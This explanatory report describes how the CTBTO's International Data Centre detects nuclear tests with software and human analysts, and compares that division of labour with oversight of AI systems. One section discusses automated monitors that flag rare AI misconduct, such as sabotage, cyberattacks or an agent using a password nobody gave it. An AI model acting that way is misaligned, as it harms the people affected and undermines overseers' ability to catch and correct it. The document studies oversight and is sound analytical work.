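# Nuclear test monitoring as a model for AI oversight: automated detection with analyst review

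## What does nuclear test monitoring do, and why compare it with AI oversight?

Nuclear test monitoring detects nuclear explosions anywhere on Earth and distinguishes them from earthquakes, mine blasts and other sources of ground shaking. Some governments run their own systems. There is also one international system, in which more than 300 stations and laboratories send data to a centre in Vienna. Software there draws up a list of events, and human analysts correct it. Oversight of AI systems often works in a similar way, with software flagging suspect behaviour and a small staff checking the flags. The Vienna centre has worked this way for more than two decades, looking for explosions that almost never happen, and has kept records of its work.

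### The treaty and its network

The international monitoring system exists because of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1996 and opened for signature on 24 September that year. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian, in every environment. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna prepares for its enforcement. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) points out that the ban has no minimum size. A test equal to a few tonnes of TNT would break the treaty, as would one a thousand times larger.

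Thirty years on, the treaty is still not in force. It takes effect 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies it. Those are the states that took part in the final negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors at about that time. Thirty-five have ratified and nine have not. Membership is otherwise close to universal, with 187 signatories and 178 ratifications in February (CTBTO, 2026). Tonga raised those totals to 188 and 179 in July, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a reprint of the CTBTO's press release.

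The United States is among the nine. President Clinton signed the treaty the day it opened for signature, but the Senate voted it down in 1999. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, opponents argued, among other things, that adversaries would find ways to cheat undetected. Doubts about the monitoring were part of the political fight over the treaty almost from the start. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023.

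Until the treaty enters into force, the organisation exists only as a preparatory commission, but it has built most of the monitoring system and runs it provisionally. It had 340 staff in July 2025, including the analysts, and a budget of about $139 million for that year.

The International Monitoring System (IMS) is the network of stations that the treaty prescribes. On completion it will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the state of each part at the end of 2025:

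| Facility | What it records or does | Planned | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary seismic station | Ground motion, sent to Vienna continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic station | Ground motion, for extra detail on events already found | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic station | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound station | Sound in the air, too low for human hearing | 60 | 54 |
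| Radionuclide station | Radioactive particles and, at 40 sites, gases | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratory | Analysis of samples | 16 | 14 |

In total, 307 of the 337 facilities were certified, and the organisation still gave that figure in July 2026. It has since certified an infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica, according to the builders' November announcement, *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (University of Alaska Fairbanks). Certified stations do not always work, and in 2024 the average data availability of the certified primary seismic stations was about 88 percent.

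Seismic stations matter most for the comparison with AI. Every known nuclear test since China's last atmospheric explosion in 1980 has been underground, and seismology is the most effective technology for monitoring underground tests, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a review of the technical issues for the United States. The other technologies cover the oceans and the atmosphere, but they can also help with underground tests. For example, radioactive gas leaking from the site can show that an explosion was nuclear, which seismic waves alone cannot.

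All the data go to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna, which processes them and makes both the data and its own event lists available to member states. The centre's analysts are responsible for the quality of the lists. Under the treaty, the states rather than the centre judge whether a nuclear test has taken place, and they are responsible for any accusation they base on the lists. Some states also have other sources. The National Research Council rated US national monitoring, much of it classified, as superior to the CTBTO's.

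### From signal to bulletin

A good seismic station may pick up tens or even hundreds of signals a day, many from nearby sources. A *detection* is a moment that software marks as the arrival of a signal at one station. An *event* is a single source, such as an earthquake or an explosion, inferred from detections at several stations. *Association* means deciding which detections at different stations came from the same event. This is hard because seismic waves take minutes to cross the planet, so two signals that arrive at the same moment in Norway and Australia may be unrelated, and waves from several events can overlap at one station. A *bulletin* is the final list of events, with an estimated time, place and size for each.

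Software at the IDC searches incoming data for detections and groups them into a list of proposed events. It produces three such lists as more data arrive, and the third, SEL3, is ready about six hours after real time. Analysts start from SEL3. They adjust the details of events, delete those they judge false, separate events that the software has merged and add some that it missed. Everything they save goes into the Late Event Bulletin (LEB). The events that also meet a minimum standard of evidence make up the Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB), which is the official list. Automatic rules then screen out reviewed events that look natural, so that states can concentrate on the rest. CTBTO reports that in 2025 a working group of member states approved a newer program, NET-VISA, to supply the list from which analysts start.

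For the size of an event, seismologists use magnitude. Body-wave magnitude (mb) comes from the strength of waves that travel through the Earth's interior, with corrections for the depth of the source and its distance from each station. The scale is logarithmic, so waves from an event of magnitude 4 are ten times as strong as those from an event of magnitude 3. Governments, on the other hand, care about yield, the energy of an explosion, which they express in tonnes or kilotons of TNT. Getting from magnitude to yield takes a formula that past tests have calibrated. For the former Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan, the National Research Council gives

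mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y),

where Y is the yield in kilotons. For Nevada, where the rock weakens the waves more, the first number is 4.05. An explosion of one kiloton would therefore register as magnitude 4.45 in Kazakhstan and 4.05 in Nevada. Run the other way, a reading of 4.45 means one kiloton in Kazakhstan but about 3.4 kilotons in Nevada. These formulas also assume that nobody has tried to muffle the explosion. The practical floor for the network as a whole is a yield of about 500 tonnes, the smallest test that CTBTO considers it able to identify.

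### Missed events, spurious events and rare targets

An event list can omit a real event, called a *missed event*, or include an event with no real source, called a *spurious event*. Spurious events typically arise during association, when software groups detections that do not belong together.

Suppose 100 real events occur in a day. The software lists 120 events, of which 80 are real and 40 are spurious, and misses the other 20 real ones. *Recall* is the share of real events that are on the list, which is 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. *Precision* is the share of listed events that are real, which is 80 out of 120, or about 67 percent. Engineers can usually raise one by accepting a lower value of the other. If they set the software to list events on weaker evidence, it will find some of the 20 missing events, but it will also list more spurious ones, and an analyst has to spend time on each.

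Suppose the analysts correct every list perfectly for 100 such days. They then have 10,000 real events, one of which was a nuclear explosion. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are of the kind sought, is 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that a screening rule never sets aside an explosion and correctly sets aside 99 percent of natural events. It leaves about 101 events for closer study, and 100 of them are natural. As a detector of explosions, the rule has a recall of 100 percent and a precision of about 1 percent. A rule that called every event natural would miss the explosion but still be right 99.99 percent of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure when the target is rare.

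The real base rate is lower than the invented one. According to the National Research Council, about 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4 worldwide. At that rate, there have been roughly 200,000 since the start of 2001. The Council on Foreign Relations counts six nuclear tests in the same period, all by North Korea, the most recent in September 2017. That is about one test for every 33,000 events, before counting smaller events.

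Small events are difficult to monitor because there are so many of them. The number rises about tenfold for each unit of magnitude a monitor goes down, from 21 a day above magnitude 4 to about 210 above magnitude 3. The treaty bans explosions of any size, but looking for smaller explosions means detecting many more small earthquakes too. The IDC has no plans to extend its official bulletin to weaker events because there would be too many to review. The supply of human labour therefore partly limits what the system reports, and better sensors alone would not remove that limit.

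### The parallel with AI oversight

A company that runs a large AI system has a similar problem. The system produces far more answers and actions than its staff can read, and nearly all of them are harmless. One common response is an *automated monitor*, which is software, often itself an AI model, that flags particular outputs or actions. It might flag a conversation about making a weapon, or a software agent that has used a password nobody gave it. In *human review*, a person examines a case, usually one the monitor has flagged, and decides what it was and what should happen next. *Scalable oversight* is a broader term for methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for them to check unaided. Many of these methods give part of the checking to other AI systems.

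Machines make enormous numbers of initial judgments both at the monitoring center in Vienna and in an AI company, and only a few people are qualified to overrule them. The events that matter are rare in both settings, so false alarms can far outnumber true ones. If one AI session in 10,000 involves real misconduct and the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent sessions, reviewers will see about 100 false alarms for every true one, even if the monitor never misses. Missed events and false alarms are both harmful. A missed nuclear test could let a state improve its weapons while others keep to the ban, and a false alarm could lead to an accusation against an innocent government. With AI, a missed case could be an act of sabotage or a cyberattack, while false alarms interrupt legitimate work and use up the reviewers' time.

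The seismic case is worth studying mainly because it is so well documented. The IDC's archive spans about 30 years and holds both the events the software proposed and the analysts' decisions about them, so researchers can count the events that analysts deleted or added. Researchers can also check the analysts' work against other seismic networks, which record many of the same earthquakes. AI developers can hardly have anything comparable yet, if only because their systems are so new. Even in the seismic record, six tests are far too few to calculate a reliable miss rate for nuclear explosions, so nearly all the error rates describe performance on earthquakes and other ordinary events. It is an open question whether those rates apply to nuclear explosions, and overseers of AI have to ask whether their own monitors' error rates on ordinary cases apply to the rare ones that matter.

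Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who is well known for warning about the risks of advanced AI, also helped to design NET-VISA. According to the blog post *A convincing sales pitch for probabilistic programming* (2017), which summarises a lecture he gave on the long-term future of AI, his group cut the error rate from about 30 percent to about 10 percent within months. Russell offered this as a success story for AI techniques, and the blogger notes that he was not drawing an analogy with AI risk. He did make a nuclear comparison at a United Nations meeting in 2024, recorded in ITU's *AI Governance Day*, but it was with the safety of reactors and the accident at Chernobyl.

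In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties*, the policy researcher Tim Fist cites seismic monitoring as a technology that made an agreement possible. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) looks for lessons for AI treaties in the history of nuclear verification, including test bans. Both are about how states could check on one another's AI programmes, not how software and analysts divide the work of judging individual cases. No published comparison on that narrower question has been found, so any lesson for AI oversight is an inference from the seismic record that seismologists have not endorsed.

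## How does software turn ground motion into a list of events?

Software at the International Data Centre (IDC) first detects signals at each station, then associates them across the network. According to CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*, nobody intervenes until the third automatic list, SEL3, is complete. The software's settings therefore strongly influence what the analysts look at.

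*CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a manual chapter written mainly by the organisation's own staff, gives the main settings, though some may have changed since. The IDC's detailed user guide dates from 2002, and a conference abstract, CTBTO's *The "IDC Processing of SHI Data" User Guide* (2021), describes it as outdated.

### Detecting a signal at one station

The software detects signals by comparing the ground's motion over about one second with its motion over about the previous minute. Wind, traffic and ocean waves shake the ground all the time, and the amount varies from hour to hour, so a fixed limit on amplitude would produce far too many detections on a stormy day and miss weak signals on a quiet one.

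For most seismic stations it works through the data in blocks of ten minutes. It looks for spikes, gaps and stuck values, repairs what it can and excludes the rest. Then it filters the record into frequency bands, such as 1 to 2 cycles per second, because a weak signal may stand out in one band and be invisible in the others. In each band it calculates a short-term average (STA) and a long-term average (LTA):

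STA = average of |x| over a one-second window

new LTA = (1 − 1/L) × old LTA + (1/L) × STA

Here x is the recorded motion and L is the number of samples in 60 seconds. At 40 samples a second, L is 2,400, so each new sample moves the long-term average by 1/2,400 of the gap between the two averages. The STA value in the second formula comes from slightly earlier, which keeps a new signal from immediately raising the long-term average. When STA/LTA exceeds a threshold, the software declares a detection. For single stations, the threshold ranges from 3.5 to 6, depending on the band.

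Suppose the background motion averages 2 units and a wave averaging 8 units arrives. When the wave fills half of the one-second window, the STA is 5 and the ratio is 2.5. When it fills five-sixths of the window, the STA is 7 and the ratio is 3.5, which it must exceed to trigger a detection in the most sensitive band. The ratio peaks at about 4. If the shaking continued at the same strength, the long-term average would also rise, and the ratio would drop below 3.5 about four seconds after the wave arrived. The higher long-term average makes it hard to detect a small event just after a large one. If it were 6 units, a new wave would have to average more than 21 to trigger a detection.

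The method assumes nothing about the shape of a signal, which Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, considers both a strength and a weakness. It works for a wave from any source, but it ignores the many other ways in which signals differ, so a burst of local noise can trigger it just as an earthquake can. Up to 90 percent of all detections may be false, according to Arora, Russell and Sudderth in *NET-VISA* (2013).

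### Measuring direction and naming the wave

The software next refines each detection's arrival time by looking for the moment that best divides the record into noise before and signal after. This can move the original trigger time by up to two seconds. The IDC assumes an error of roughly 0.7 to 1.7 seconds for these automatic times and 0.1 to 1.1 seconds for times an analyst has set.

The software measures amplitude as half of the largest swing in a six-second window around the arrival, then uses it to calculate the body-wave magnitude (mb). Coyne and colleagues describe the procedure as tuned to finding explosions and telling them apart from earthquakes. It underestimates the magnitude of large earthquakes, partly because the window is so short. The IDC's figure for the great Sumatra earthquake of 2004 was 5.7, while the US National Earthquake Information Center's was 7.2.

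Two more measurements describe the path of the wave. *Azimuth* is the compass direction from the station to the source. *Slowness* is the time the wave takes to sweep across one kilometre of the Earth's surface. Waves from a distant source come up steeply and reach neighbouring points at almost the same moment, so their slowness is lower than that of waves from a nearby source, which travel more nearly along the surface. Azimuth and slowness together roughly locate the source, even from a single site.

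Arrays measure a wave's direction and slowness best. An array is a group of sensors spread over an area from a few hundred metres to 60 kilometres across, and 30 of the 50 primary seismic stations are arrays. A passing wave reaches the sensors one after another, with delays that depend on its direction and slowness. For most arrays, the software tries many combinations of the two and keeps the one that best aligns the signals. Adding the aligned records together also makes weak signals easier to see, because the signal is much the same at every sensor while the noise differs. In theory, the gain grows with the square root of the number of sensors, so 16 sensors would make a station four times as sensitive. Kitov notes that the real gain is somewhat lower.

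The other stations have sensors at only one site, which record up-down, north-south and east-west motion. The fastest waves, called P waves, push and pull the ground along their direction of travel, so the direction of the shaking shows roughly where they came from. Because this estimate uses data from only one site, noise can easily distort it, and the errors are typically much larger than for an array.

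The last step at the station is to name the wave. After the P waves come the slower S waves, which shake the ground from side to side. Seismologists call each combination of wave type and route through the Earth a *phase*, and standard tables contain more than 100. At an array, the first guess depends mainly on apparent speed, which is one divided by slowness. The exact limits vary by station:

| Apparent speed | Delay over 2 km | First guess |
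| --- | --- | --- |
| 11.0 km/s or more | 0.18 s or less | P wave from more than about 2,200 km away |
| 5.7 to 11.0 km/s | 0.18 to 0.35 s | P wave from a nearer source |
| 2.9 to 5.7 km/s | 0.35 to 0.69 s | S wave from a nearer source |
| 2.9 km/s or less | 0.69 s or more | Noise |

At single-site stations, the software uses other clues, such as whether the ground moved in nearly a straight line. It applies either fixed rules or a chain of three small neural networks. The first separates signals from noise, the second distant from nearer sources, and the third P from S waves. The next stage can change these labels.

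### Finding events that fit the detections

The network produces many thousands of detections a day. Any group of them might in principle belong to one event, and the number of possible groups roughly doubles with each new detection. Ten detections can form 1,023 groups, and twenty can form more than a million. *PEDAL* (2011), a paper by Ballard, Draelos and colleagues from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, points out that this limits how sensitive the stations can be. If operators set the detection thresholds very low to avoid missing an explosion, the extra detections can slow the association program or even stop the flow of data.

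The IDC's program for this step is Global Association. It has run since about 2001 with only minor changes, and Kitov still described it in 2026 as the source of SEL3, though NET-VISA is due to replace it. Global Association divides the Earth's surface into cells. For a source in any given cell, it can predict when a wave should reach each station, from which direction and with what slowness. It then goes through the cells and looks for sets of detections that match these predictions.

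Suppose that waves from a certain cell take 6 minutes to reach station A, 10 minutes to reach B and 13 minutes to reach C. Station A has a detection at 12:06:00. If it came from this cell, the event happened at 12:00:00, and waves should have reached B at 12:10:00 and C at 12:13:00. The program finds detections at B at 12:10:01 and at C at 12:13:02, both from about the right direction, and proposes an event. It would leave out a detection at B at 12:10:40 because that is too late. The program allows small differences because the source may lie anywhere in the cell and the predicted travel times contain errors.

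The same three detections will often fit the neighbouring cells too, so this search produces many versions of one event. Heck (2021), in *Geophysical Monitoring System (GMS) Global Associator (GA)*, describes the version at the US National Data Center, which monitors nuclear tests for the American government. The program builds every event it can and gradually filters the candidates down to the best ones:

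1. It takes one detection as the possible first arrival from a cell.
2. It looks for supporting detections at other stations.
3. It removes candidates that duplicate one another.
4. It calculates a more exact location for those that remain.
5. Where two candidates share a detection, it applies rules to resolve the conflict.
6. It checks whether each surviving event has enough evidence.

To locate an event at the IDC, the software adjusts latitude, longitude, depth and time so as to minimise

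Σ ((observed − predicted) / σ)²

The sum covers the arrival times, azimuths and slownesses used to locate the event. The expected error σ combines measurement error with error in the travel-time model, so precise observations count for more. A time that is 3 seconds off adds 4 to the sum if σ is 1.5 seconds, but 1 if σ is 3 seconds. The software normally stops when the next adjustment would move the event by less than half a kilometre and half a second. It also calculates an ellipse on the map that should contain the true location with 90 percent probability.

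The rules are a practical way to handle an enormous search problem, but Ballard and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the program had proved difficult to tune and that the quality of SEL3 had changed little in a decade.

Another weakness of the classical methods is that they do not count a missing detection against an event, even when the station should have detected it. In *Application of Detection Probabilities in the IDC Global Phase Association Process* (2011), Kværna, Ringdal and Given describe an SEL3 event in Northwest Africa that four stations had supposedly detected. They used past events to estimate how likely each station was to detect an event of that size at that place. The probability was close to zero for three of the four stations. The station TORD had a 98 percent chance of detecting the event but had not done so. The event was clearly false, and the analysts had not accepted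 it. The researchers call it typical of many false associations in SEL3, though they add that most events on the list are real.

A missing detection is not always evidence against an event, because the station may have been out of order. Kværna and colleagues therefore checked whether each station was sending data at the time. NET-VISA routinely takes missing detections into account.

### Three lists in six hours

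Global Association runs three times on the same stretch of data. The first run produces a list called SEL1 about an hour after real time. It uses data from the primary seismic stations and the hydroacoustic stations, which transmit continuously.

SEL1 also determines what further data the IDC collects. Auxiliary seismic stations send recordings only on request. For each event the primary network finds, the software automatically requests data from all auxiliary stations within 30 degrees, or about 3,300 kilometres, and from any others likely to have detected it. Each request specifies the station and the start and end times. In 2012, both requests and replies were sent by email. If the primary stations miss an event, the software doesn't request auxiliary data for it, even if an auxiliary station is right next to the source.

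SEL2 follows about four hours after real time. It includes the auxiliary data and infrasound, which arrives later because sound travels slowly through air, taking nearly three hours to cover 3,000 kilometres, compared with about six minutes for a P wave. SEL3, at about six hours, adds data that came in late. States can see all three lists, so they get preliminary results quickly.

### How much evidence an event needs

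To decide which events to list, the IDC uses a points system called the *event definition criteria*. Each measurement that helps to locate an event earns points. These are the values for the first wave to reach a station:

| Station | Time | Azimuth | Slowness | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary seismic array | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Primary single-site seismic station | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
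| Hydroacoustic station | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Infrasound station | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Auxiliary seismic station | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Azimuth and slowness measurements from arrays add twice as many points as those from single-site stations, in line with arrays' smaller errors. Later waves from the same event can also add points. For example, the arrival time of an S wave at a primary station adds 0.7.

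An event needs at least 3.55 points to appear on an automatic list and 4.6 to enter the Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB). The REB also requires at least three primary stations, a term that here includes hydroacoustic and infrasound stations. Some sources give the REB's pass mark as "more than 4.5", which comes to the same thing because all the values are in tenths. With first P waves alone, the results look like this:

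| Stations | Points | Automatic lists | REB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One array, one single-site station | 3.2 | No | No |
| Two arrays | 3.6 | Yes | No |
| Three single-site stations | 4.2 | Yes | No |
| One array, two single-site stations | 4.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Three arrays | 5.4 | Yes | Yes |

Auxiliary stations add nothing to the score because, as Kitov explains, the treaty uses them to improve the description of an event, and the primary network must first establish that the event occurred. In some places this rule excludes many real events. *Earthquake catalog improvements and their seismic hazard impacts for the Arabian Peninsula* compares the events analysts saved between 2009 and 2014 with those that reached the REB. Around the Dead Sea, analysts saved 184 events, but only 4 qualified. Most were too small for the distant primary stations to detect, and the nearby stations that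 did record them were auxiliary.

The pass marks exist partly because some of the thousands of detections each day will match by chance. A chance match between two stations is much more likely than one among three or four. More stations also usually give a more accurate location.

Analysts review every event on SEL3, so the lower mark of 3.55 also directly affects their workload. Ballard and colleagues describe the result as a compromise between missing real events and creating false ones for analysts to reject. If the mark were 3.2, one array and one single-site station would be enough to put an event on the analysts' list.

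The higher mark applies only after an analyst has examined and saved an event. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2025), in *Influence of Event Definition Criteria (EDC) on IDC SHI products*, found that the share of saved events it keeps out of the REB rose from about 4.5 percent in 2002 to about 26.5 percent in 2024, as the network grew and the software changed. Analysts saved 24,114 events in 2002, of which 23,082 entered the REB. In 2024 they saved 47,553, of which 34,849 entered. Of the excluded events from 2015 to 2024 that had at least 3.5 points, 70 percent scored 3.6 or 3.7, about what two arrays provide.

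Nikolova and Spiliopoulos, who work at Geoscience Australia, propose accepting events with two primary stations and more than 3.5 points, provided that the location ellipse is smaller than 10,000 square kilometres. They estimate that this would enlarge the REB by 10 to 17 percent. The estimate includes only two-station events that analysts have already reviewed and happened to save. If such events belonged in the REB, analysts would presumably have to search for all of them, and their time already limits how many small events it includes. Many of the additions would also be of limited use for enforcement, because the treaty restricts an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, a tenth of the largest ellipse that the proposal would allow.

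## What do the analysts do, and how much work is it?

Analysts at the International Data Centre (IDC) check every event on SEL3, the last automatic list, and then look for events the software missed. On an average day in 2013, SEL3 contained 149 events. The analysts saved 117 events in the Late Event Bulletin (LEB), and about 92 of those qualified for the official Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB). By 2014, the initial check of one day's data took more than 70 hours of analyst time.

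### Correcting the automatic events

The work has five steps, according to Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, a 2023 poster by IDC staff. They are a first pass through SEL3, scanning with software tools, manual scanning, review and quality checking. In the first pass, an analyst compares each automatic event with the recordings and makes whatever corrections it needs:

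| Problem | What the analyst does |
| --- | --- |
| An arrival time is slightly wrong | Moves it to where the signal begins |
| A wave has the wrong name | Renames it |
| The direction or slowness at an array looks doubtful | Measures it again |
| A station recorded the event, but its signal is missing | Adds the detection |
| A signal is noise or comes from another source | Removes the detection |
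| Signals from two sources form one "mixed" event | Splits the event in two |
| Signals from one source form two "split" events | Merges them |
| The event has no real source | Rejects it |
| A real event is not on the list | Builds a new one |

Small timing errors matter because they shift the event's estimated location. Suppose a wave is moving across the Earth's surface at 15 kilometres per second when it reaches a distant station. If the software marks the arrival one second late, that reading would place the source 15 kilometres farther from the station.

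The names analysts give the waves also matter, especially for working out depth. Some of the energy from a deep source travels up to the surface, bounces off it and follows the P wave to the station as a wave called pP. If the source is 100 kilometres down, pP arrives roughly 25 seconds after P, and the gap is shorter for shallower sources. Graham and Le Bras note in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics* that the pP waves analysts identify are important because they help to fix the depth. A depth of 100 kilometres rules out a nuclear test, since nobody can place a bomb that deep.

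Analysts must correct nearly every SEL3 event by hand, according to Pejic and Spiliopoulos (2019), in *International Monitoring System's Detection and Screening Capability in Australia*. They state this as background and give no count, but the figures in Graham and Le Bras make it plausible. Of the arrivals in REB events, analysts had retimed 47 percent, renamed 32 percent and added 23 percent. If each arrival had an independent 47 percent chance of needing a new time, an event with six arrivals would have a 2 percent chance of needing no retiming. Errors probably cluster in the worse events, so more than 2 percent of such events may need no retiming.

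### Searching for missed events

After the first pass, analysts scan for real events missing from SEL3. Ali and Alamneh describe three ways of doing this in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*.

One tool, the theoretical scanner, shows when waves from a possible source should have reached each station. The analyst then looks for signals at those times.

Analysts can also press the NET-VISA button to see events that the newer association program has found and that they have not yet reviewed. All the analysts have used it since January 2018.

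In manual scanning, analysts read the raw waveforms and look for signals that do not yet belong to any event, especially after large earthquakes and in regions of interest. As of 2020, they did not systematically scan each day's recordings, but they followed up a strong unused signal if they came across one while checking something else. A weak event that both tools miss can therefore easily go unnoticed.

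Most of the events that analysts add by scanning are below magnitude 4 and have fewer than eight arrivals that help to locate them. Estimates of the share of the REB that analysts add themselves range from about 17 percent (Ali and Alamneh) to as much as 40 percent (Kitov 2026, *Spatio-temporal evolution of low-magnitude seismicity*).

### Review and the two bulletins

In the review step, analysts check the location, arrivals and other measurements of each saved event. The last step is a check on the quality and consistency of the bulletin. The IDC has two grades of analyst, and lead analysts review the work of associate analysts and give them feedback, according to a CTBTO vacancy notice (2025).

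To save an event in the LEB, an analyst normally needs usable signals from three seismic stations at different sites, two infrasound stations or two hydroacoustic stations. An event recorded by two primary arrays and one auxiliary station can therefore enter the LEB, but with only first P waves it has too few points and too few primary stations for the REB. Graham and Le Bras also list a category for events "of particular interest", which leaves room for judgment.

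Analysts have to do much of the work on an event before they know whether it qualifies for the official bulletin. Adding or renaming a signal can give an event the points it lacks, and removing one can drop it below the threshold. Events that end up only in the LEB can therefore take as much work as those that qualify.

### The number of events

Between 2000 and 2024, analysts saved about 1.02 million events, and 80 percent of them reached the REB. The yearly REB totals come from Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*:

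| Period | Automatic events (SEL3) | Saved events (LEB) | Official events (REB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 54,327 | 42,782 | 33,710 |
| Per day in 2013 | 149 | 117 | 92 |
| 2024 | — | 47,553 | 34,849 |
| Per day in 2024 | — | 130 | 95 |
| June 1999 to May 2023 | 1,270,000 | 945,000 | 760,000 |
| 2000 to 2024 | — | 1,019,870 | 815,005 |

The difference between the first two columns was 11,545 in 2013. Analysts must have rejected or merged more automatic events than that, because the LEB also includes events they built themselves. The number rejected or merged is the difference plus the number of events they built.

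The official bulletin (REB) understates how much the analysts' workload has grown. It has listed roughly 34,000 to 39,000 events a year since 2009, except in 2011, when the Tohoku earthquake struck Japan. Between 2013 and 2024, its annual total rose by only 1,139 events, while the annual total in the LEB, which holds all the events analysts save, rose by 4,771. About three-quarters of the additional saved events therefore did not enter the REB.

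### The time it takes

In 2003, analysts took an average of 1.5 hours to make the first pass through one hour of data. By 2014 they took more than three, according to Pearce (2015), in *The waveform analyst workload paradox*, a conference abstract by a member of the CTBTO's staff. Pearce attributes the increase partly to the denser network and the introduction of infrasound, which joined routine analysis in 2010. The automatic processing of seismic data had changed little.

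The CTBTO does not appear to publish the average time analysts spend on each event, but it can be roughly estimated. In 2013, the software proposed about 6.2 events an hour and the analysts saved about 4.9. At three hours of work per hour of data, that is 29 minutes for each automatic event, or 37 for each saved one. The same calculation for 2003 gives about half an hour per saved event. By this estimate, the work increased mostly because there were more events, though each event also took somewhat longer. The estimate leaves out the later review and quality checks. Analysts also probably spend much less time on an obvious false event than on overlapping signals that are hard to separate.

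Better software can create more work, which is the paradox in Pearce's title. If it proposes more events, analysts have more to check, even when all the new events are real. The software saves labour overall only if it reduces retiming, remeasuring and rejecting by more than the work these extra events add.

### Staff and training

The CTBTO does not appear to publish the number of analysts either. Pearce describes them as the organisation's most numerous specialists, with the most costly tasks, and calls reducing their number an important long-term goal. At three hours of work per hour of data, the first pass takes 504 hours a week. That is enough work for nearly 13 people at 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays or sick leave.

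Qorbani and colleagues report that at least 20 percent of the workload is beyond the unit's capacity, and that the unit often needs two external helpers. Associate analysts do about 55 percent of the work and lead analysts 25 percent. The number of events has risen a lot over the years, but the number of analysts has risen only slightly. If two helpers did exactly the remaining 20 percent, the whole job would take ten people. Pearce's figures give a somewhat different estimate, but both suggest a team of perhaps ten to twenty, in an organisation with 340 staff.

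Shift patterns do not seem to be public. The section's chief plans its operating schedules, according to a vacancy notice on the job site Impactpool, and most of the section's staff review IDC data and bulletins.

New analysts are hard to find quickly because the work is specialised. The CTBTO has run its own courses for people from member states, partly to maintain a pool of candidates. A course that ended in December 2009 lasted three and a half months, according to CTBTO's *Maintaining its pool of analysts*. Five of the ten trainees studied seismic, underwater sound and infrasound data, and the other five studied radionuclides. One of the trainers, Misrak Fisseha, had taken the course ten years earlier and later became an associate analyst, then a lead analyst. An earlier course lasted six months, and four of its five trainees were soon to return to Vienna as seismic analysts, according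 to CTBTO's *Sixth International Data Centre training course completed*.

The 2025 vacancy notice for a lead analyst lists a degree in geophysical science or a related field and at least five years' experience analysing geophysical data. Lead analysts also train new associates and coordinate their work so that the bulletins come out on time. So when the workload suddenly rises, the people best able to train additional staff are also among the busiest.

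### The deadline

The IDC aims to issue the REB within ten days of the events, and will have two days once the treaty is in force. The deadlines partly reflect the treaty's provisions for on-site inspections, according to Coyne and colleagues. Inspectors need to arrive soon after a suspicious event because some of the evidence, including short-lived radioactive gases, fades.

A shorter deadline doesn't change the average amount of work, but it leaves less time to spread out the peaks. With ten days, analysts can finish the work from a busy Saturday during the following week. A two-day deadline gives them about 42 hours after SEL3 is ready to complete every step from the first pass to the final check, including at weekends. A unit that often needs outside help to meet the ten-day target would probably need more analysts, a reserve it could call on at short notice, or software that left much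 less to correct.

### Great earthquakes

The analysts' workload can rise sharply after a great earthquake, which sets off thousands of smaller ones, called aftershocks, in the same area. The REB contains 1,137 events for 26 and 27 December 2004, the days of the Sumatra earthquake and the Indian Ocean tsunami, according to CTBTO (2005). An average two-day period in 2003 had about 136.

Of the 1,137 events, 1,054 were Sumatra aftershocks. The other 83 came from the rest of the world, well below the usual number. Chance may explain some of the shortfall, but strong aftershocks also hide weak signals from elsewhere and leave analysts less time to search for them.

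Analysts apparently still have not finished reviewing the aftershocks from 2005. A 2025 poster by Villagrán and colleagues marks some of them as awaiting analysis but does not give the number. Analyzing them now would probably do little for enforcement, but the official record for that year is incomplete without them.

The Tohoku earthquake of 11 March 2011 had about 10,000 recorded aftershocks in the following months, according to CTBTO's *One year after Fukushima*. Kitov and Saragiotis, in *Recovery of the largest aftershock sequences using waveform cross correlation*, count 743 REB events in the area on the first day alone. At half an hour each, reviewing them would have taken about 370 hours, roughly five times as long as the normal first pass through a day's worldwide data. That excludes the false events analysts had to reject, which numbered in the thousands across the study's four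 aftershock sequences.

The software also performs worse at such times, so the work grows faster than the number of earthquakes. Large aftershocks produce many later waves. The software can mistake these for the first waves of new events and combine them incorrectly in a huge number of ways. It also misses real aftershocks, probably in part because it does not accept two similar P waves at the same station within 90 seconds. Aftershocks from one area produce similar waves and often follow one another more closely than that. Analysts had to build 23 percent of the Tohoku events in the REB from scratch.

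Even when the software found an aftershock, it could place the event in the wrong part of the world. Analysts moved 201 of the automatic events by more than 4 degrees, or about 450 kilometres. For 34 of them, the error was between 15 and 153 degrees, or about 1,700 to 17,000 kilometres.

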